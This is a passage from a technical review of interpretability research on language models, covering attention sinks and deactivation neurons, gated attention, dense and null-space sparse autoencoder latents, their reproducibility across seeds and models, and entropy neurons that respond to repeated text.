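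Cancedda's result doesn't imply that deactivation neurons write to the null space, because it concerns a signal in the BOS token's own stream, where it determines the BOS key. A deactivation neuron changes the query at a later token. Writing to the null space would avoid disturbing the logits, but the mechanism doesn't require it.

Sun and colleagues took a different approach to studying the same large vectors, whose extreme entries they call massive activations. In LLaMA2 13B, they traced these activations to the same MLP that Cancedda had identified. This MLP is gated, and in the neurons responsible, both sets of input weights respond to nearly the same direction, so doubling the input's component along that direction roughly quadruples the output.

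The first token triggers this amplification because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply a fixed transformation to it, which steers its vector towards the amplified direction. In every Llama and Qwen model tested, more than 98 per cent of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first, but few did so later in the text.

Normalisation then removes most of what distinguishes one such token from another. Suppose a vector in LLaMA2 7B has one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of about 1. Normalisation divides each entry by about 15.7, so the large entry becomes about 64 and the others about 0.06. The key then depends almost entirely on the large entry. This helps explain how an ordinary word at the start of a text can serve as a sink, as BOS does.

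### Sinks as an off switch

Deactivation neurons make the most sense if attention sinks let heads turn off in contexts where their output wouldn't help. A head comes closest to producing no output when it puts its attention on a token with a short value vector.

The idea is older than the term "attention sink". *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that many heads in BERT, an earlier language model, attend heavily to a separator token. Attending more or less to that token had little effect on the model's outputs, which supported the view that attending to it lets heads do nothing.

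Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the preceding token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest in their example and the BOS token's is the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. In LLaMA2 7B, Guo and colleagues identified a head that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text.

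*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports similar behaviour in heads that contribute to an arithmetic task in which every answer is off by one. Many of these heads attend to BOS, mostly at positions that have no causal role in the task. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating heads with strong BOS sinks has little effect. We would expect this of heads that are usually off, even if they are useful when on. For example, ablating the apostrophe head might seem harmless on a text with few apostrophes.

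The most persuasive evidence comes from giving heads another way to switch off. Sun and colleagues trained models with a gate that multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. They compared a gate that depends on the current token's residual-stream vector with one that is the same for all inputs. The table shows these models and several of their other variants. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of heads whose average attention to a sink exceeds a threshold.

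| Change to the 7B model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate on each head, controlled by the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

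The context-dependent gate almost eliminated the sinks, while the fixed gate barely reduced them. Gates controlled only by the token's position or its starting vector left sink ratios of 41.1 and 31.1 per cent. Heads apparently stopped relying on the first token only when they had another way to respond to the context. A deactivation neuron would supply this kind of context-dependent signal in a model without gates.

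### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that transformers need to limit how much their tokens mix, which would explain why a model keeps more than three-quarters of its heads mostly off. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors may become too similar to tell apart. Attention to BOS slows this down because it replaces attention to tokens that would contribute more information.

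They support the argument with an upper limit on how much a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

sensitivity ≤ C^L × Σ (ᾱ₁ ᾱ₂ … ᾱ_L)

The sum covers every path from i to j through the layers. Each ᾱ combines the heads' attention weights for one step of the path, with an extra term for steps that stay at the same token. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. In the earlier four-token example, raising the BOS score reduced the weight on every other token from 0.25 to 0.017. For a path that crosses between tokens in three successive layers, the product of these weights falls from about 0.016 to 0.000005. The formula ignores that changing a token can also change the attention weights. It also gives only a maximum, so the actual sensitivity may be much lower.

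Barbero and colleagues then tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread. The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed BOS. But removing BOS may also give the model an input unlike its training data, and the resulting disruption could account for some of the extra spread. In one of their own small models, which always had BOS first during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

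The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. The Llama 3.1 results fit the first prediction, though models of different sizes can differ in other ways. Barbero and colleagues tested the second by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common with longer contexts.

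Sun and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. Their 7B model still had a sink ratio of 42.1 per cent when they trained it on contexts of at most 256 tokens. When they counted the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the ratio fell to 13.0 per cent. Counting it only from position 2,048 onward reduced the ratio to 1.2 per cent, although perplexity rose to 10.6. If sinks mainly protected against mixing over long contexts, a model trained only on predictions with long contexts should have the highest sink ratio.

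The two experiments differ in model size, amount of training and how they varied context length, so neither simply refutes the other. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by reducing the influence of distant ones, which fits their observation that sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens. It is less clear why removing the early positions from the loss should eliminate sinks, since those positions have the fewest distant tokens to ignore.

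Over-mixing could still explain why so many heads in large models are inactive, even though sinks disappear in gated models, because a gate also limits mixing. But the disappearance of sinks is evidence against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that they are necessary for learning to use long contexts.

### A by-product of softmax and massive activations

The way models train could also make sinks strong, even if strong sinks bring little benefit. Guo and colleagues studied this in a small artificial task, where they could follow the process step by step. The model reads a sequence of characters and predicts the next one. In most cases, the probabilities for the next character depend only on the current one, and the MLP can learn them. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the model has to copy the character before the trigger, which requires attention.

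A one-layer transformer with a single head learned to attend to the preceding character after a trigger and to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token elsewhere. Removing the attention layer ruined the model's ability to copy that character but left its other predictions intact, so the model needed the head only after triggers. Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after about 1,000 training steps, but the BOS attention score kept rising and the BOS value vector kept shrinking after that.

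Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. When BOS has a small value vector, attending to it causes less interference than attending to other tokens, so training raises its score. More attention to BOS then makes any remaining value there more disruptive, and training shrinks it further. In a simplified version of the model, if the BOS value vector stays small and uniform, the BOS score grows approximately as

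α(t) = ½ log t

where t is training time. Training for 100 times as long would add about 2.3 to the score. This growth never stops, but it becomes slower and slower.

Replacing softmax with ReLU removed the sink in this task, because a head can then give every token zero attention. Guo and colleagues also cite evidence that replacing softmax with a sigmoid prevented sinks in language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Softmax therefore seems to be an important part of the cause. But the mathematical model also has equally good solutions without a large BOS score, so it doesn't fully explain why trained models end up with strong sinks. It also assumes that it is sometimes better for the head to be dormant, so it complements the off-switch account by explaining why the switch takes this form and may become stronger than necessary.

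The evidence that massive activations cause sinks is weaker. In a slightly deeper model trained on the same artificial task, Guo and colleagues removed the first layer's output, and both the large BOS vector and the sink disappeared, so the sink in that model evidently depended on the large vector. But Sun and colleagues reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 by adding normalisation after each block, and the sink ratio barely changed. Their model with a bounded function in place of normalisation had even smaller activations and more sinks. Massive activations are therefore a common way to create a sink, but models trained without them can still form sinks.

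Based on the gate experiments, the best-supported function of sinks is to switch attention heads off, and softmax is the main reason heads use a token for this. Over-mixing remains a plausible explanation for how sinks vary with model size.

### Deactivation neurons in models without sinks

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained gated models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, far more than Sun and colleagues used. They tested a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion. The simplest version of their gate gives each head the output

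o′ = σ(w_g · x) o

where o is the head's original output, x is the current token's normalised residual-stream vector, w_g is a learned vector for that head, and σ is the sigmoid function, which always gives a number between 0 and 1.

With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent overall, and from 83 to 4 per cent in layer 21. (The 46.0 per cent reported by Sun and colleagues is a share of heads, not of attention.) The gated models also performed better. After training on 400 billion tokens, the 15-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 5.79 with one gate per head and 6.03 without gates. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the extra non-linearity, so its size doesn't measure how much harm sinks do.

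A model with gated attention heads can be used to test directly whether deactivation neurons serve to silence heads by directing their attention to BOS. If they do, training should produce few of them in a gated model, because the gates can already silence heads. Neurons with unusually high values of h should be rarer than in an ungated model, and removing one from a head's input should have much less effect on the attention to BOS.

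The function might survive by another route, however. A neuron could close a gate by writing in the direction opposite to w_g. For a gate, the corresponding score would be

h_gate = w_out · w_g

with w_out again rescaled to length 1. A negative score would identify a candidate for switching the head off. If such a neuron lowered w_g · x from 0 to −3, the gate would fall from 0.50 to 0.05. Path ablation could test this by removing the neuron's contribution from the gate's input alone. Finding these neurons would suggest that models learn to silence heads with individual neurons even when the mechanism differs. Finding none would leave open whether the gate had made dedicated neurons unnecessary or whether they were never common.

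A sparsified GPT-2 might provide a simpler comparison. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a 12-layer model that was trained further to make its attention sparse. On short Wikipedia passages, its attention to BOS was concentrated in the first three layers and close to zero from layer 5 onwards, while the original model's attention to BOS remained high in the later layers. Researchers could identify deactivation neurons in the original, then check whether the same neurons still affected the same heads after the extra training. They couldn't include L4.3594, which belongs to a 24-layer model.

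Putting information into a sink can also weaken it. *BOS Summary* (2026) changes how Qwen vision-language models read the prompt, so that the BOS token carries information about it. Later layers then give less attention to BOS and more to the tokens with content, though the size of the change varies between models. The usual score h would need modification in this setting because k_BOS would depend on the prompt. A researcher would have to recompute h using each input's k_BOS and check whether the same neurons still scored highly.

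The literature search found no tests of deactivation neurons in any of these models.

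## Looking for the same functions in sparse autoencoder latents

Individual neurons explain only part of what a language model does. In the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, at most about 4 per cent of neurons were universal, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) give superposition as the reason neurons are hard to compare across models. Two models could both lower their confidence even if neither had one neuron dedicated to doing so.

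The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be studied instead of neurons. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and a decoder vector d, which is its entry in the SAE's dictionary. These correspond to a neuron's input and output weights, and W_U d is the latent's direct logit effect. Unlike a neuron, a latent describes the model's activations but is not part of the model. Ablating one in the residual stream means changing the stream's component along d, which may be the combined output of many neurons and heads.

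### Latents that fire on many tokens

SAE training favours latents that are inactive on most tokens, but some latents fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. These are usually hard to label from the text that activates them, and some researchers have tried to get rid of them with an extra penalty during training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that many of them reflect real signals in the model. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope.

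To find out whether SAE training creates dense latents by itself, they identified the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25, the model's last layer. They set that part of every activation vector to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. With dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the comparison SAE. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

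Dense latents therefore depend on something in the residual stream. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses that part of the stream, or that each dense latent corresponds to one signal in it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, while others may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions.

Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. To measure this, the team computed a score for each latent i:

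s_i = max over j ≠ i of [cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)]

where e is a latent's encoder weights. If a latent's encoder weights and decoder vector have cosine similarities of −0.96 and −0.95 with those of its partner, the score is 0.91. Most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the team found no such duplicates. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Small and in a second type of SAE.

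Opposite pairs of latents probably occur because a latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a pair usually describes a single direction. The entropy neuron L23.945 and the anti-entropy neuron L22.2882 also have nearly opposite output weights, but they are separate components of the model.

### Six kinds of dense latent

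Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track or affect | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, input throughout |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
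| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Dense only in the final layer |
| Null-space | Directions that W_U maps almost to zero | Last layers |
| Principal-component | The direction along which activations vary most | Usually one opposite pair |

The alphabet latents resemble prediction and suppression neurons. At layer 25, the team found 114 latents for which at least 90 of the 100 most strongly promoted or suppressed tokens began with the same letter. Twenty-one of these latents were dense, making up a fifth of all dense latents at that layer.

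Context-binding latents show why activating text can be a poor guide to function. The opposite pair 7541 and 2009 alternated between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The team steered the model towards one latent or the other and used a second language model to judge which latent's activating examples the output resembled. The result was undecided in 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 per cent when they came from other texts. The pair may help the model keep track of the current topic, although the team notes that the latents could instead represent something general that is hard to describe.

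The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

### Null-space latents and entropy

The null-space latents are the closest match to entropy neurons. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues projected each latent's encoder weight vector onto the ten residual-stream directions with the smallest singular values of W_U, then divided the projection's length by the length of the whole vector. This ratio resembles the ρ that Stolfo and colleagues used for entropy neurons, except that ρ uses output weights. For a random direction in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, the ratio would be about 0.07.

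At layer 25, 99.6 per cent of latents had a null-space share below 0.2, and the team called the rest null-space latents. This cutoff is loose, since a share of 0.2 by length is only 4 per cent of the squared length, while the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small had almost all their output weights in the null space. Even so, 75 per cent of the null-space latents were dense, and these made up 40 per cent of all dense latents at that layer. The figures imply that fewer than 1 per cent of all latents were dense and, if the SAE had 16,384 latents, that about 65 were null-space latents.

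The text that activates null-space latents gives little idea of what they do. Their direct logit effects aren't much help either, because they mostly promote tokens the model rarely saw in training. The latents probably promote these tokens because training did little to shape the tokens' rows of W_U.

The team therefore tested these latents by ablation. For every latent with a share above 0.3, using one from each opposite pair, they replaced the residual stream's component along its decoder vector with a learned constant, the SAE's decoder bias. They measured the resulting change in the entropy of the next-token prediction, and did the same for 50 randomly chosen latents. Some null-space latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect.

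Ablating 14325 lowered the entropy, so the signal along that direction normally makes the model less confident. Freezing the normalisation scale made the effect much smaller. The combined activation of 14325 and its opposite, 13748, also correlated strongly with the model's output entropy. Only the final RMSNorm and W_U come after layer 25, so these results are good evidence that Gemma 2 2B regulates confidence through the same mechanism as GPT-2's entropy neurons.

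The random latents are a weak comparison because nearly all of them would be sparse, and removing a direction that carries little signal should have little effect. Comparing latent 14325 with other dense latents whose activations are equally large would be a fairer test of whether the null space matters. The choice of comparison affects how unusual 14325 appears, but not the result of freezing the scale.

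The ablation also can't show where the signal comes from, because it removes everything that neurons and heads in any layer have written along that direction. Researchers could compare the decoder vector of latent 14325 with the output weights of the last-layer neurons. A few close matches would suggest that the latent mostly summarises entropy neurons. If there were no close matches, many components might each contribute a little, in which case a search for individual entropy neurons would miss much of the mechanism.

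Other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues speculate that some track the attention-sink signal, which Cancedda found in the same part of the residual stream. This seems unlikely for the dense ones at layer 25. Cancedda's signal is on the BOS token, which appears once per text, while a dense latent fires on at least a tenth of tokens. The last few layers of LLaMA2 also erase the signal. The signal could still explain some null-space latents that are not dense, or latents in earlier layers.

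### Latents that might switch attention off

None of the SAE studies discussed here reports a latent that switches an attention head off. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues based their classes of dense latents on position, topic, part of speech, output scores, entropy and the main directions of variation, so such a latent could be among the dense ones they left unexplained. Many heads are inactive on most tokens, and a latent that kept one of these heads off would probably fire often enough to count as dense.

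Researchers could easily adapt Gurnee and colleagues' score h to latents by replacing the neuron's output weights with the latent's decoder vector d, then test the highest-scoring latents by path ablation. Latents might even suit this search better than neurons. For example, three neurons in GPT-2 Medium act on the head L15.H8, and one latent might capture their combined effect.

### Different latents from the same activations

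Before looking for a latent such as 14325 in another model, researchers need to know whether it would appear in another SAE trained on the same model. The work on universal neurons varied the language model's seed. The studies below keep the language model the same and change only the SAE's starting weights, so any difference between the latents comes from the SAE.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner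 with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. In a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

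Dense latents may be more reproducible than average. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently firing latents tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one. But many of the unshared latents fired more often than shared ones, so a high firing rate doesn't guarantee that a latent is shared. They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the collection can't show whether latent 14325 would appear again with a different one.

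Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and chose one as a reference. For each latent in the reference SAE, they calculated

p = (number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

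Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The average p was about 0.75, which can't be compared directly with the 42 per cent from Pythia, partly because they matched only decoder vectors. Requiring one-to-one matches hardly changed their result.

The type of SAE had a large effect. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, while a JumpReLU SAE, the type used in Gemma Scope, learns a threshold for each latent. Explained variance, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

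| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE for several sparsity levels) | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable SAE type had the worst reconstruction. Elsewhere, the paper reports 44.7 per cent stable and 8.0 per cent unstable latents for what appears to be the same setup as the table's last row, so small differences in the table may not mean much. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8 per cent. It was lower in TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at 0.5 to 4.2 per cent in the three layers tested with the same dictionary size, which did not include layer 25.

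The unstable latents in GPT-2 also had less effect on the model's predictions. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and many responded to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Gerasimov and colleagues masked random sets of each kind and passed the reconstructions back into GPT-2. Masking unstable latents increased the next-token loss much less than masking stable ones, even when they masked four times as many unstable latents.

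In control SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of the latents were stable across seeds, but automatically generated descriptions of them could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. Stability across seeds is better evidence, though it doesn't show what the latent does.

The share of latents that match between SAEs also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict matching as Paulo and Belrose. For one TopK-style SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the matched share was 2 per cent at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28 to 47 per cent. By 25 to 50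 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference, so two SAEs can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well with largely different latents. In two of the paper's three example matches, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights, which would make matches easier to find.

### The same subspace along different directions

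A latent can fail to reappear even when the information it carries is present in every SAE. Suppose that one SAE describes a three-dimensional part of the residual stream with latents along the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second SAE uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors, and they span the same space. But the cosine similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is always either 0.67 or −0.33, so at a threshold of 0.7 the SAEs would have no latents in common.

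Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. The decoder vectors of unstable latents occupied a subspace with an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of the full residual stream, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. The main directions of this subspace in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in others, so the subspace was reproducible even though the individual latents were not.

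The effect also appeared in artificial data made from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost perfectly with every seed, while latents for the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many features into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though instability in real models may have other causes too.

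The null space of W_U is a small subspace of this kind, so the same problem could affect null-space latents. A new SAE might split the signal from 14325 among several latents, so that no single latent matches it. Researchers could check this by ablating all the null-space directions in each SAE and measuring the entropy, first with the normalisation scale free and then with it frozen. If the effect recurred across SAEs but the individual latents did not, the function would be reproducible and only the choice of latents would depend on the seed.

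### Matching latents across models

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different models that share a tokeniser. They paired each latent with its best-correlated counterpart in the other model, much as Gurnee and colleagues had matched neurons. They then used SVCCA to measure how closely the two sets of decoder vectors line up after a linear transformation, which allows for the models' different directions and numbers of dimensions.

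For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired latents. A stricter comparison of the distances between latents gave a correlation of only 0.195, still far above the random result of 0.0004. The relations between the paired latents are therefore similar in the two models. But SVCCA compares whole sets of latents, so a high score doesn't mean that any particular latent has an exact counterpart.

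The scores also cover only a selected part of each dictionary. The team removed pairs whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, pairs that shared no keyword among their top five tokens, and duplicate matches. Typically about 20 per cent of the pairs remained. These filters make sense for comparing concepts, and groups of latents for months or emotions did match well between models. But the filters would probably remove most position and null-space latents, which aren't tied to particular words. The results therefore provide little evidence about functional latents, even though a latent that fires on a tenth of tokens should be among the easiest to match by activation.

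Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the method to the same two Gemma models and found a peak score of 0.73, also in the middle layers. Because it used the same models, this result is a useful check on the calculation but adds little independent evidence. The average score fell to about 0.37 in a layer near the end of the larger model, and null-space and alphabet latents become common in the last layers.

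A low score is hard to interpret, because the SAEs may differ even if the models don't. Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, two closely related models of the same size, and found a score of only 0.3 at layer 25. One SAE had 65,536 latents and the other 32,768, and they used different activation functions. Layer 25 is also fairly late, and scores tend to be lower in late layers of other models too. We therefore can't tell from this score how much the two Llama models differ.

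To separate these effects, researchers need to compare two SAEs trained on the same model, using the same measure they use across models. Suppose 60 per cent of latents have a close match in another SAE for the same model, and 45 per cent have one in an SAE for a different model. Differences between SAEs would then account for the 40 per cent without a match in the first comparison, and only the further 15 points could be attributed to differences between the models. The SAEs should have the same type, size and amount of training data in both comparisons. Matches should be based on activations, because decoder vectors from different models don't share a coordinate system.

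### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training a single dictionary for all the models. *SharedSAE* describes one for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share the same latents, so latent 500 is the same dictionary entry for all four. Because the models' tokenisers differ, the method compares activations at the ends of matching stretches of text.

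During training, the SAE adds up the four models' normalised activations and selects one set of active latents for all of them. Half the time, one randomly chosen model determines the selection, which prepares the SAE for use with one model at a time. The training loss also requires the latents computed from one model to reconstruct the activations of the others.

The shared SAE explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. This small loss shows that a shared set of latents can cover most of what separate SAEs capture. Correlations between latent activations across models were also 1.8 times as high for the shared SAE as for separate SAEs matched after training. Much of this agreement results from the training objective, which rewards latents that work in every model. The correlations were still higher when latents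 were selected separately for each model, so they did not depend on forcing all four models to activate the same latents.

A dictionary shared across the last layers of the four models would make their functions easier to compare. Each latent would have a decoder vector in every model, so researchers could ablate the same latent in all four and measure the entropy, first with the normalisation scale free to change and then with it frozen. Similar results would be direct evidence of a shared mechanism for regulating confidence. If ablating the latent changed the entropy in only one model, its activations would be correlated across models even though its function differed.

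## Measuring what these neurons do to a model's behaviour

Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changes its average loss by only 0.1 per cent. This may be because the neurons have little effect, or because they lower the loss on some tokens and raise it nearly as much on others. Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect of single neurons on individual tokens to distinguish between these explanations. They then studied repeated text, where entropy neurons are unusually active.

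### Hedging on ordinary text

Neuron 11.2378 is one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation, lowering it to its average only when it was higher. This removes the neuron's strong responses. Ordinary mean ablation would also raise its activation wherever it was below average.

Clipping slightly reduced the loss where the model had predicted the right token, but increased it considerably where the model had confidently predicted a wrong one. The neuron therefore acts as a hedge against confident errors. After "Mes" in one passage from C4, GPT-2 Small confidently predicted "otherapy", as in "mesotherapy". The text continued differently, and the neuron's activity limited the loss. Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern for the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228.

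In the earlier example, halving the logits from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0 raises the loss by about 0.27 nats if the top token is correct and lowers it by about 1.73 if the third token is. This hedge lowers the average loss if the top token is right less than about 87 per cent of the time, assuming the third token is correct whenever the top one is wrong. If the second token is correct instead, the threshold is about 74 per cent.

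The pattern of small increases and large decreases in loss is weaker evidence than it looks. Any change that flattens the probabilities will tend to raise the loss on confident correct predictions and lower it on confident errors, even if it applies equally to every token. A useful hedge should be stronger where the model is more likely to be wrong. One could test this by comparing the neuron with a fixed temperature that raises the average entropy by the same amount. If the neuron gave a lower loss, its benefit would depend on how its effect varies across tokens as well as on its average effect.

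### Induction heads

Repeated text is useful for studying confidence because the model can often predict the next token by copying. Induction heads do this copying. Suppose a text contains "Mr. Smith" and later "Mr." again. An induction head at the second "Mr." attends to "Smith", the token that followed the first "Mr.", and raises its score as the next token.

To find these heads, researchers run the model on a sequence of L random tokens that appears twice. Random tokens leave the model little to go on except copying. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, score each head by

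induction score = (1/L) Σ A(L + j, j + 1)

where A(t, k) is the attention that position t gives to position k, and the sum runs over j from 1 to L. Position L + j holds the second copy of token j, and position j + 1 holds the token that followed its first copy. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1.

### Entropy neurons in repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens from C4 and repeated them to make a 200-token input. GPT-2 Small's average loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially, and entropy neurons had the largest changes of any neurons in the final layer.

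The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. Clipping 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 raised it slightly, so these two neurons seem to make the model a little more confident when text repeats.

The 70 per cent figure is the largest reduction at any position, and it is relative to an entropy that repetition has already made small. If repetition had lowered the entropy from 3 bits to 0.5, for example, a further 70 per cent reduction would remove only 0.35 bits. The neuron still accounts for much of the uncertainty that remains while the model is copying.

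Few ordinary texts repeat 100 tokens exactly, so Stolfo and colleagues also tested 1,000 C4 sequences that contained a repeated six-token phrase. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it reduced entropy by at most 20 per cent. This test is probably the better guide to the neuron's effect in normal use.

The shorter phrases also revealed a different neuron, 11.2870, which fires strongly on the first few tokens of a repetition and then becomes less active. It raises entropy when copying is most likely to be wrong. After a second "Mr.", the next word might be "Smith" again or a new name, but after 50 repeated tokens, the 51st is likely to be a repeat too.

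### A signal that text is repeating

If entropy neurons respond to repetition, they presumably receive information from the induction heads. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by silencing heads, forcing them to attend only to BOS as inactive heads usually do. In the second copy, neuron 11.2378's activation averaged about 9. Silencing the strongest induction head, L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), reduced it to about 4. Silencing non-induction heads that usually attend to BOS had little effect.

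Silencing either of the next two induction heads, L5H5 or L6H9, made little difference. But silencing both along with L5H1 lowered the activation further, almost to its level in the first copy. Testing each head separately would have suggested that these two were unimportant. Other components can compensate for a missing head, which is a general problem with ablations before the last layer.

An induction head could affect neuron 11.2378 through the particular token it copies or through a general signal that the text is repeating. To separate these, the researchers replaced L5H1's output with its average over the second copy. The average is the same vector at every position, so it can't indicate which token comes next. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to 8. Silencing the head had lowered it by about 5, so the constant vector preserved roughly four-fifths of the head's effect.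 The head therefore seems to affect the neuron mostly through a general repetition signal.

However, that signal isn't enough by itself. When Stolfo and colleagues added the same average outputs in the first copy, where nothing had repeated yet, the entropy neurons hardly responded. They suggest that a later component may require a second signal, such as one from heads that detect duplicate tokens. Alternatively, adding average outputs from repeated text to text that hasn't repeated yet may be too unnatural for the later layers to respond normally.

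Direct contributions to the neurons' activations also suggest an intermediate step. For five of the six entropy neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was not especially strong and often pushed the activation in the wrong direction. The MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and the attention head L11H8 contributed much more. Only neuron 11.2870 received a strong direct contribution from the induction heads. L5H1 raises this neuron's activation at the start of a repetition and lowers it later, which would explain why it is active only briefly.

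### Token frequency neurons in repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with six token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. Four of them became much more active in the second copy. Clipping three of these, including 23.417, raised the entropy more than clipping random neurons did, so these neurons make the model more confident in repeated text.

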